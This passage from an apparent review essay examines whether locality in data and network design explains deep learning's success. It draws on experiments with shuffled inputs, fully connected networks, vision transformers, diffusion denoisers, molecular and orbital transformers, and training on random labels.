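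Three networks that favour nearby inputs were trained. The first was convolutional. The second, S4, processes a sequence in order and carries forward a summary of what came before. The third used local self-attention, in which each position can draw only on a small window around it. As the number of swaps grew, entanglement rose and the accuracy of all three networks fell substantially. The same happened with three convolutional networks trained to pick out aeroplanes in small grey photographs from CIFAR-10.

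A harder version of the audio task used all 35 words, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Each recording had 2,048 numbers, which were completely shuffled in the same way for every recording.

| Network | Original order | Shuffled | Shuffled, then rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Local self-attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

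The last column comes from a method for putting shuffled inputs back in a useful order. It splits the inputs into two equal halves that depend on each other as little as possible, then splits each half the same way until every block contains a single input. Finding the split with the lowest entanglement would take far too long, so Alexander and colleagues instead look for the one with the smallest sum of absolute correlations between inputs on opposite sides. In the swapping experiment, this sum had a correlation of 0.974 with the entanglement.

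The method can recover part of the order that a local network needs without using the labels, because the recordings have enough local dependence, unlike Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's independent coin tosses.

Rearranging the inputs restored only between an eighth and a third of the lost accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suspect that this is because their theory leaves out the benefits of translation invariance. Their method may lose those benefits because it groups inputs into blocks without determining which half of each block should come first. That leaves 2,047 choices of order for 2,048 inputs, and a wrong one can swap two stretches of sound. This wouldn't affect a tree with separate weights at every node, but it would affect a convolutional network, which applies the same filter everywhere and so relies on a sound producing the same pattern wherever it occurs.

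With recordings stretched to 50,000 numbers, rearranging raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 15.0% to 65.6% and S4's from 18.2% to 82.2%. This experiment had about five times as many recordings. Neighbouring numbers were also much closer together in time, and so more alike, which probably made them easier to match. The gain on CIFAR-10 was small, from 35.1% to 38.2%. Rearranging the columns of three tabular datasets also helped, but a method based on decision trees, which ignores column order, still beat all three networks on each dataset.

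### What a fixed shuffle leaves intact

Applying the same shuffle to every example changes only the positions of the numbers. Each number still depends on the same other numbers, just as strongly as before, and anyone who knew the shuffle could undo it without losing anything. The table therefore doesn't show that shuffling destroys the structure of the data.

A fully connected network doesn't need to undo a fixed shuffle of the pixels. Each unit in its first layer has a weight for every input, so if we move the weights along with the inputs, the unit computes the same sum. By the symmetry that Li, Zhang and Arora used in their proofs, training on shuffled pictures therefore gives the same accuracy as training on intact ones, apart from chance. This holds for any data, so when a fully connected network does equally well on shuffled pictures, we learn nothing about whether the pictures have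 local structure.

With the right training, convolutional networks can also use the information in shuffled pictures. In an experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025), networks had to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs after a fixed shuffle of their pixels. Networks whose spatial filters stayed at their random starting values did almost as well as networks with fully trained filters. In the random-filter networks, the trained weights only combined values at a single position, and training adapted them to the mixing that the random filters provided. But the original photographs served as the correct answers in that task. A classifier gets only a label such as "cat" for each shuffled picture, which provides much less information about where the pixels belong.

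*Beyond Classification* (2026) tested several ways of disguising pictures on a jigsaw task, in which a network must put the pieces of a picture in their correct places. The puzzles remained solvable after a fixed shuffle of the pixels, even though the picture as a whole no longer made sense. The paper warns that a network may be using clues introduced by the disguise, so this result doesn't show that the natural fit between the pieces survived.

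If the pixels of every picture are completely shuffled in a new order each time, only the number of pixels of each colour remains, and no network could recover the rest. A milder version changes the order of whole patches at every training step but leaves the contents of each patch intact. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that transformers trained in this way do not develop a spatial organization tied to position. Such an organization requires each position to keep the same meaning throughout training.

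An experiment with a fixed shuffle tests whether the network suits the order of the pixels. The fall in accuracy shows that a convolutional network works far better with pixels in their natural order than in a random order. It doesn't show whether this is because of local connectivity or weight sharing, since the shuffle makes both useless. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train a locally connected network without shared weights on intact and shuffled pictures.

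### One set of pictures, several tasks

Shuffling can also help distinguish local dependence in data from a local target function, if the pictures stay the same and the task changes. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) did this with CIFAR-10 in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, scrambling the photographs in two ways. Top-down scrambling rearranges large blocks first, then progressively smaller ones. Bottom-up scrambling starts with the pixels inside small blocks and preserves the coarse layout until the end. Both lead to the same complete scramble. They trained and tested each network on pictures scrambled in the same way.

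A deep convolutional network recognized objects best in intact pictures. Its advantage over fully connected networks with the same number of parameters shrank as either kind of scrambling increased, and finally disappeared. Scrambling did not affect the fully connected networks, as the symmetry requires. A tiny convolutional network with about 6,000 parameters roughly matched a fully connected one with a single layer of 10,000 units and about 31 million parameters. When Deza and colleagues repainted the photographs in the textures of various paintings, making texture less of a clue to the object, the tiny network beat all the fully connected ones.

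Another task was to estimate the average colour of each picture. This is a plain average over all the pixels, so one linear unit per colour can compute it, and the position of the pixels doesn't matter. On intact pictures, a shallow fully connected network had a lower error than the deep convolutional one. Scrambling the pictures improved the convolutional network until the two were about equal. Local connectivity was a handicap in this task, even though the photographs were the same as before and had the same dependence between neighbouring pixels. Whether local connectivity is useful therefore depends on the task as well as on local dependence in the data.

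The results on texture are harder to interpret. Deza and colleagues turned each photograph into a texture and trained networks to name the category of the original object. Convolutional networks did slightly better than fully connected ones, but scrambling hardly affected any of the networks. Deza and colleagues conclude that texture perception isn't hierarchically local. This is surprising because, in their own account, texture depends on products of local features, which a small filter can't use after a complete scramble. The networks may have relied mainly on colour, since the textures took their colours from the original photographs and scrambling doesn't change how much blue or green a picture contains. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about texture.

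### Fully connected networks with millions of pictures

Other experiments leave the pictures alone and remove locality from the network. Until recently, few researchers had measured how well a fully connected network could do with modern training. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) knew of no published result for one trained on ImageNet. They shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, trained several fully connected networks on them, and compared these with ResNet18, a standard convolutional network.

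Some of their networks trained only on the dataset in question. Others first trained on about 12 million pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, then briefly on that dataset. Augmentation means altering the training pictures at random, here by cropping them, flipping them and blending pairs of them. All the fully connected networks in this table have six blocks of layers.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
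|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| Fully connected, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, 12 million extra pictures, no augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| Fully connected, 12 million extra pictures, augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| ResNet18, augmentation, no extra pictures | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network reached 93.2% with 50,000 training images. The fully connected network came close, but it needed 240 times as many extra images. A version twice as deep reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 43.3% on ImageNet.

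The gap on ImageNet is partly due to the position of objects in the pictures. Bachmann and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet are often off-centre, while those in CIFAR-10 are usually in the middle. When they averaged the deeper network's answers over 100 random crops of each test picture, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.3% to 51.5%, a much larger gain than on CIFAR-10. Weight sharing helps a network recognize the same object in different places, so not all of the remaining gap is due to the lack of local connectivity. The comparison also favours ResNet18, which had the pictures at their original size.

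Fully connected networks need more training examples than convolutional networks, but they take less computation to run. Bachmann and colleagues compared networks of similar size on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. A fully connected network with 67 million parameters took 67 million operations per picture, or one per parameter. ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, took 13 billion, because it applies each filter at many positions. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters took 23 billion. At the training speed the paper reports, 800 passes through the 12 million pictures take the fully connected network a little over four days on a single graphics processor.

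As the number of pictures N in the first stage of training grew, the part of the error on CIFAR-100 that more data could remove fell roughly as N^(−0.35), so halving it takes about seven times as many pictures. Each picture has 12,288 input values. For a fully connected kernel method learning a general smooth function of that many inputs, the formula of Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart gives a factor of about 2^12,288. The comparison is loose, because the kernel method can't learn new features and the formula uses a different measure of error. But it shows that a network doesn't need local connectivity to escape the curse of dimensionality on photographs, so something else about the pictures or the task must make the problem manageable.

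### How augmentation brings locality back

The network reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10 with 12 million extra pictures but no augmentation. The same network did better, at 75.4%, with augmentation and only the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.

Bachmann and colleagues describe augmentation as an indirect way of giving the network an inductive bias. A crop moves the whole picture a few pixels to one side, and a flip exchanges left and right. Both require knowing how the pixels are arranged, so neither would be possible if the pixels came in an unknown order. A fully connected network trained with these changes has no locality in its wiring, but it gets thousands of examples of which pixels are neighbours. Training without augmentation is therefore the fairest test of whether such a network can discover locality by itself, and the network did badly on that test even with millions of pictures.

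Transformers provide a similar example. In CutMix, a common augmentation, the computer pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) found that CutMix determined whether transformers trained on a moderate amount of data learned to concentrate their attention on nearby patches, with no overlap on this measure between networks trained with and without it. Cutting out a rectangle also requires knowing how the pixels are arranged in a grid.

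### Transformers on patches

Vision transformers have less built-in locality than convolutional networks but more than fully connected ones. Their attention can link any two patches, even in the first layer, but the network processes the 256 pixels of each patch together and applies the same weights to every patch.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that transformers trained on very large datasets could compete with the best convolutional networks of the time, with substantially less training computation. According to *IBiT* (2025), they needed between 14 million and 300 million images to outperform convolutional networks. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) reports that the 2020 study also tested hybrids, which add convolutional layers at the start of a transformer. The hybrids did better than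 pure transformers on smaller datasets, but the difference disappeared on larger ones, as we should expect if built-in locality substitutes for training examples.

Training methods complicate the comparison. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) quotes the 2020 study's conclusion that large-scale training "trumps inductive biases", but also notes that older convolutional networks reached similar accuracy once researchers trained them with modern methods. That fits the small difference between ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. An early attempt to train transformers without a huge image dataset used a convolutional network as a teacher, so the transformer probably acquired some of that network's inductive biases by learning from its outputs.

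According to earlier work summarized in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025), transformers still do worse than convolutional networks when data are limited, but commonly do better when data are plentiful. *IBiT* adds learned masks that make attention behave more like convolution, which lets transformers learn from much smaller datasets without a teacher network. But the masks supply both locality and equal treatment of all positions, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the transformers were missing.

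### One token per pixel

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed the patches as well. Their transformer treats each pixel as a separate token and learns its position vectors from random starting values. Its design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make no difference.

| Task and network size | Patches of 2 by 2 pixels | Single pixels |
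|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Single pixels also worked slightly better for recognizing types of flower and estimating depth in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that locality is useful but "not fundamental" for vision.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify photographs well with no built-in information about which pixels are close together, but it doesn't show that removing locality does no harm. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels contains very little locality, and smaller patches also give the network more tokens, which usually helps. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare their pixel transformers with a convolutional network. The ResNet18 in the previous experiments reached 75.6% on CIFAR-100, but it was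 trained differently, so we can't use it to judge the effect of locality. Nguyen and colleagues also generated pictures with single-element tokens and got slightly better results than with patches, but those tokens were codes from another network that had already shrunk the picture eightfold in each direction, so each code summarized a neighbourhood.

Even if locality isn't necessary for accuracy, grouping neighboring pixels into patches makes image networks practical to run by greatly reducing computation. Attention compares every token with every other. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of the usual size, which requires about 38,000 comparisons per layer. With one token per pixel, there are 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion comparisons, or 65,536 times as many.

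### Why shuffling hurts more than removing patches

Nguyen and colleagues also trained an ordinary vision transformer, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, on ImageNet pictures in which they had swapped some of the pixels, making the same swaps in every picture.

| Share of pixels moved | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| 4% | 81.9% |
| 40% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 77.5% |
| 99.6% | 57.6% |

The transformer tolerated a great deal of disorder. With 80% of the pixels moved, each patch still has about 50 pixels in their proper places, which may be enough for a rough view of its contents. With 99.6% moved, only about one pixel per patch remains in place. For the same number of swaps, swapping distant pixels did more damage than swapping nearby ones.

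The last row seems to contradict the success of the pixel transformer, since neither network can use built-in locality. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weight sharing explains the difference. A pixel transformer applies the same weights to every pixel, which makes sense because a pixel is the same kind of thing everywhere in an image. The patch transformer applies the same 256 sets of weights to every patch. After the shuffle, the first pixel of one patch might come from the sky and the first pixel of another from a dog's nose, with no common relation to the other pixels in their patches, so sharing the weights no longer makes sense. If this is right, much of the damage in shuffling experiments, including those on speech, may come from losing useful weight sharing rather than locality. But the two transformers also differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

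Removing the position vectors, the network's only direct information about where each patch came from, lowered accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.2%. This small drop counts against the idea that networks recognize objects by assembling parts in the right arrangement. But the network might have worked out some of the layout from the way edges and colours continue from one patch to the next. *Beyond Classification* reports that networks can solve ordinary jigsaw puzzles of up to 64 pieces with high accuracy.

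### What would count against the argument from physics

These results refute the claim that deep learning on images works only because of local connectivity. Most versions of the argument from physics don't require that claim, but they do require that photographs and the tasks people use them for have local structure, and that networks benefit from it.

For object recognition, the evidence so far supports this weaker claim on three points where it could have counted against it. It suggests that convolutional networks recognize objects less well in shuffled photographs than in intact ones, that fully connected networks without crops or flips need more examples than convolutional ones, and that the gap between the two narrows with more data. Differences in training make that narrowing hard to measure precisely, but a gap that stayed the same or widened would have suggested that convolutional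 networks were benefiting from something that examples can't teach.

Defenders of the argument can explain the success of transformers and fully connected networks by saying that a general network learns locality when it has enough data. This is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because the success of any network is then consistent with it, whether or not locality was built in. Defenders therefore need to derive separate predictions from this reply, such as that successful general networks will have local connections or local attention after training, and that general networks without them will do worse.

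There is some evidence that networks don't learn locality automatically. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* notes that large vision transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet collection did not develop local attention in their early layers, while a smaller one did to some extent. So the amount of data a network needs to learn locality depends on its size. In a preliminary experiment, Deza and colleagues started a network with the connections of a convolutional one and added about 4,100 random long-distance connections to the 72,900 local ones in its first layer. The overall strength of the added connections kept growing throughout training, whereas gradient descent should have weakened them if it favoured locality.

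Even when a network does learn locality, this shows only that neighbouring inputs are related. It doesn't confirm that local interactions in physics are the reason, since neighbouring words in a sentence are also related, and local forces don't explain their order.

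## Locality found in trained networks

If general networks succeed because they learn locality from examples, locality should be visible in them after training. Image generators allow the most exact tests because researchers can compare the pictures a network produces with those a theory predicts.

### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

A trained diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time, each time estimating the clean picture from the noisy one. For any set of training pictures, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all the training pictures, where the weight of each is the probability that adding noise to it produced this noisy picture.

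Suppose each picture has a single pixel, and there are two training pictures with values of +1 and −1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perfect denoiser estimates the original value from a noisy value x as tanh(x/σ²). For x = 0.2, the estimate is 0.20 when σ is 1, but 0.98 when σ is 0.3, because a value slightly closer to +1 is much stronger evidence for +1 when there is less noise. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that this creates a feedback loop. The closer the partly denoised picture is to one training picture, the more weight the denoiser gives that training picture, and the closer the next step comes to it, until the process ends with a copy. Real diffusion models generate new pictures, so they can't have learned the perfect denoiser.

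### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli proposed that locality and weight sharing keep convolutional networks from copying their training pictures, and they derived the best possible denoiser with both restrictions. It estimates each pixel from a small square patch around it in the noisy picture. It compares this patch with every patch of the same size, at any position, in the training pictures and takes a weighted average of their central pixels. Distant parts of the picture can therefore match different training pictures, making the result a mosaic.

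In the simplest example, the training set contains one black picture and one white one, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel in a finished picture is black or white and matches the majority colour of its own patch. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition if the top edge joins the bottom, so two training pictures can generate exponentially many new ones as the height of the picture increases.

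To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same random noise and compared the finished pictures. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For small convolutional networks on four standard datasets, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96. In one case, a U-Net trained on faces, the theory worked best without weight sharing, perhaps because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

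The theory doesn't predict the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it to the trained networks at each stage of denoising. The patches start large and shrink to less than about 5 pixels near the end. Their small size late in the process explains a familiar flaw in generated images. Both the networks and the formula sometimes produced trousers with three legs, because with such small patches nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture.

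Locality was built into the formula, but only partly into the networks. In the ResNet, each output pixel could depend on at most a 17 by 17 region of a 32 by 32 picture. In the U-Net, it could depend on the whole picture, so the architecture doesn't explain why the network used such small regions. The close match between the formula and these networks is good evidence that locality, usually together with weight sharing, is why they generate new pictures. The formula matched a U-Net with attention layers less closely, with a median r² of 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. That network often produced a recognizable object where the formula gave a patchwork.

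### Is the locality in the network or the data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the locality comes from the training pictures rather than from convolution. They measured how sensitive each output pixel is to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar patterns of sensitivity, although the transformer's attention can link any two patches. Both patterns resembled that of the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. This filter depends only on the covariance matrix of the training pictures, so we can calculate it without training a network.

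The Wiener filter splits a picture into the uncorrelated patterns given by the covariance matrix and multiplies each by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the pattern's variance and σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² is 1, the filter keeps 99% of a pattern with variance 100 and 1% of one with variance 0.01. In varied photographs, broad patterns have the largest variances. When noise is high, the filter keeps only these, so each output pixel depends on a wide region. As the noise decreases, the filter also keeps finer patterns, and the region shrinks. Correlations between pairs of pixels can therefore explain the shrinking patches.

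The sensitivity patterns aren't always local. In a collection of centred faces, an output pixel near one eye was sensitive to pixels around the other eye. Lukoianov and colleagues also added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every picture in CIFAR-10 and trained a new U-Net on the altered pictures. At low noise levels, the network's sensitivity took the shape of the W, so its convolutional wiring did not stop it from learning a nonlocal pattern.

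They then built their own formula. It resembles Kamb and Ganguli's, but replaces the square patch with the pixels that matter most to the Wiener filter, and drops weight sharing. They compared it with several alternatives, including a formula from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) that also combines local denoisers. The table gives the average r² between each method's pictures and those of a trained U-Net.

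| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net, trained separately | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored far lower here than in their own tests, which used different networks. It also scored lower than the Wiener filter, which imposes no locality. The last row shows that none of the formulas comes close to fully explaining the U-Net, especially for digits.

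The experiment with the W shows that the data can determine where a network is sensitive, but not that local sensitivity improves the pictures. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that the network's design affects the quality of the pictures.

Local sensitivity is also weak evidence of local dependence in the data. The formula for the Wiener filter implies that the region shrinks to a single pixel as the noise disappears, provided every pattern has some variance. This would happen even with Gaussian data whose Hamiltonian directly couples every pair of pixels. The link between the two eyes also partly reflects how the photographs were cropped.

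### How small patches prevent copying

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) found that local formulas also predict networks with attention, but only early in training. For U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers, r² peaked at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. Networks without local wiring therefore seem to learn local denoising first and something less local later.

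Hunt and colleagues also worked out that a local denoiser copies if a noisy patch contains enough information to identify the training picture it came from. Picking out one of 50,000 pictures takes about 15.6 bits, so a patch that provides more than this leads to copying. A patch of fixed size provides more information as the noise decreases, which is why the patches have to shrink. Early in training, the networks stayed close to this boundary.

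Local denoisers can avoid the curse of dimensionality in this way. Suppose the pictures are L pixels wide and their power spectrum falls as 1/k^(2+ε), much as it does in photographs. Hunt and colleagues calculate that the number of examples needed grows as e^(L^ε). If L is 1,000 and ε is 0.3, the exponent is about 8, ignoring constants, compared with about a million if the number of examples grew exponentially with the number of pixels. In this theory, locality is a cause of generalization, because a denoiser that used the whole picture would copy its training examples. But the calculation applies to formulas with locality built in, and fully trained networks depart from those formulas.

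### When a patch is too small

A local denoiser can do well for most of the process and still fail at one crucial stage. An example is the earlier training set of one black picture and one white one. If the pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values of −1 and +1, how often could we tell the colour from the average of the noisy pixels?

| Standard deviation of the noise | From a 5 by 5 patch | From the whole picture |
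|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 51% |

Seeing the whole picture instead of a patch helps a denoiser only at intermediate noise levels, because a patch is enough when there is little noise, and even the whole picture is nearly useless when there is a huge amount. At these intermediate levels, a local denoiser can start to make one part of the picture black and another white.

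*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether a local denoiser is accurate enough. The test measures how much the rest of a noisy picture reveals about a small region beyond what a ring of pixels around that region already reveals. In an Ising snapshot, the rest of the picture adds nothing, even when the ring is one spin wide. Hu and colleagues proved that a local denoiser is accurate enough if the added information decays exponentially with the width of the ring.

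Hu and colleagues then trained denoisers with windows of various sizes on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Small windows were sufficient except during a short middle stage, at about the noise level where distant pixels began to provide extra information. Because this experiment imposed locality and measured its effect on performance directly, it is stronger evidence about performance than a resemblance between pictures. These datasets are very simple, however, and the failing stage could be longer for photographs of complicated scenes.

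Photographs also contain long contours. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model simple enough that its workings can be read from its parameters. The model represents a picture as a sum of features, and its energy function includes a term for every pair of features, near or far. After training on greyscale natural scenes, the features were short edges, each confined to a small area. But the model had also learned strong links between separate edges that lie along the same line, and many of its hidden variables had no direct connection to the pixels.

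The model removed noise far better than a version without links between features, and nearly as well as standard diffusion networks. Its features interact only in pairs, so its energy function has low order, as Lin and colleagues would expect, but the paired features need not be neighbours. The comparison with the unlinked version shows that the links improve performance, but doesn't separate the effects of short and long links.

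### Turning a leopard into a wolf

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) tested whether a generator treats a picture as a hierarchy of parts, which the experiments above do not test. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, they added noise to a photograph, stopped partway, and had a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without category labels restore it.

A little noise changed only details, such as a leopard's eyes. About halfway through the noising process, the category changed abruptly. Small features often survived this change. For example, a leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car turned into a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

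To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed 10,000 photographs and their restored versions through a ConvNeXt classifier and compared each layer's outputs for the two. In the last layer, the similarity fell sharply around the halfway point. In the early layers, which respond to small features, it fell gradually, and beyond the halfway point it was higher than in the later layers.

The random hierarchy model gives the same pattern. A hidden symbol has to be inferred from the symbols below it, which are themselves uncertain. Evidence becomes stronger as it moves up the tree if the noise is below a certain level, and weaker if the noise is above it. In a deep tree with noise above that level, almost no evidence reaches the label, although many of the lowest symbols are still recognizable. Sclocchi and colleagues showed that simpler data made of separate clusters can't reproduce all of these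 observations. Favero reports that experiments on text also confirmed the predicted transition.

Nobody built this hierarchy into the generator's training, so the result is better evidence of hierarchy in photographs than a power-law spectrum is. It is less informative about locality, because the early layers of ConvNeXt have small filters and so detect local features by design. The experiment also doesn't test whether the generator works well because of the hierarchy.

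### Local filters without convolution

Classifiers can develop locality too, but correlations between pairs of pixels may not be enough to produce it. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units on artificial 28 by 28 pixel pictures. Each picture was a random pattern of light and dark with fairly sharp edges, and the network had to distinguish patterns with longer correlations from patterns with shorter ones.

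The network was more than 98% accurate. About half of its units developed local filters, with large weights only in one small area, while the others had weights that oscillated across the whole picture. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local each unit's weights were with the ratio Σw⁴/(Σw²)², summed over that unit's weights. If the weights are equal on n pixels and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 1/n, so it is 0.05 for a filter of 20 pixels and about 0.001 for one that covers the picture. In related experiments, the local filters were spread over the whole input and looked like those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

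When Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the pictures with Gaussian ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges, no local filters developed. The local filters therefore depended on correlations among more than two pixels, the kind that Batterman and Woodward emphasize.

This need not conflict with the finding that pair correlations explain locality in diffusion models, because the two studies measured different things. Lukoianov and colleagues measured how input pixels affect one output pixel, while Ingrosso and Goldt examined the weights of single units. If Gaussian pictures have the same statistics at every position, their uncorrelated patterns are waves that extend across the whole picture. The sum of many such waves can be concentrated in one place, so a denoiser's output pixels can depend mostly on nearby input pixels even if none of its units is local.

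The network learned locality entirely from data, but in one experiment Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million examples, each only 20 by 20 pixels. It is unclear whether the local filters caused the network's good performance, since accuracy on the Gaussian pictures was only slightly lower.

### Distances between atoms

Molecules test the argument from physics more directly than images do, because the inputs are the positions of the interacting particles themselves. Most networks that predict a molecule's energy build in locality by using a graph that connects only atoms within a fixed distance of each other. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary transformer only the type and coordinates of each atom and the molecule's total charge and spin.

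After training, the attention between two atoms decreased with the distance r between them, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. In the early layers it dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers usually put the cutoff. In the later layers, the attention of isolated atoms covered a wider area than that of tightly packed ones. Some parts of the network didn't follow the trend, and one gave more attention to more distant atoms.

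Kreiman and colleagues note that electrostatic forces fall as 1/r² and electrostatic energies as 1/r. The resemblance to attention weights could be misleading, because attention weights are not forces. A 1/r² decrease also isn't very local. In a large, dense material, the number of atoms at distance r grows as r², so if attention to each atom fell as 1/r², every distance would get the same total attention.

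Kreiman and colleagues found firmer evidence by replacing the real physical law with invented ones and measuring how the network's attention changed. They kept the shapes of real molecules but calculated their energies by summing 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, with α equal to 1, 2 or 4. Attention decreased faster with distance when α was larger, and the exponent of this decrease approached α as the network and the training set grew.

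Kreiman and colleagues also compared a transformer with a billion parameters to a graph network with 6 million, each trained with about the same amount of computation. The transformer's average error was 9% lower for energies but 41% higher for forces. Built-in locality is evidently not essential for good predictions. The graph network's lower force error can't be attributed to locality alone, because the network also had built-in symmetries. Kreiman and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer would do worse if it couldn't learn local attention.

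### Planets, and locality in time

Newton's laws are local in time. If we record a planet's position r at short intervals Δt, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity, which depends only on the current position. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, and earlier positions are unnecessary.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits with near-perfect precision but had not learned Newton's law. When they tested what it had learned about gravity, they got different laws for different samples of the data.

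In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector, so nothing in the input indicated which bins were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had only partly learned their order. In a simpler experiment, Liu and colleagues found that when the number of bins doubled, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn the order equally well.

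Liu and colleagues then used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the predictions more stable. With a long stretch of past positions, the transformer represented the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continued the curve. Restricting its attention to the most recent positions led it to develop an internal representation of the gravitational force instead.

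Imposing locality in time changed how the network solved this problem, but the network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted accurately without it. The data came from a process with perfectly local dynamics, yet a transformer that could use the whole past found a global description that worked. Local dynamics therefore don't guarantee that a successful network will learn a local rule, even when its inputs are the positions of the moving objects.

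## Rival explanations, random labels and tables

The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law must have succeeded for some reason other than finding the local rule. The main rivals to locality as a general explanation are a preference for simple functions, data that vary in only a few ways, and scale. Their predictions differ from those of locality when the inputs have no neighbours, as in a table of customer records.

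### Networks that memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random labels. Both networks below fitted every training picture with either set of labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
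| Convolutional (a small Inception) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fit 95% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 100,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

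The classical explanation of generalization is that a model with limited capacity, such as a straight line fitted to fifty points, can't fit noise, so a good fit must reflect something real. That explanation fails here because the networks can fit pure noise. The two runs used the same network and training method, so the difference in test accuracy must come from the relation between pictures and labels.

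This result supports every account that appeals to structure in the data, not just locality. Random labels make the target function not only nonlocal but also rough, long to describe and impossible to build from a few simple parts. The experiment does show that structure in the pictures alone is not enough. Both runs used the same photographs, with the same dependence between neighbouring pixels, but with random labels there was nothing to learn.

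*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question of why large networks generalize at all from the question of why some generalize better than others. The true-label results also help separate the two. The fully connected network, which has no built-in locality, was five times as accurate as guessing, a gain of 42 points. Built-in locality and weight sharing can't explain that gain, but they can help explain the further 33 points.

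### A preference for simple functions

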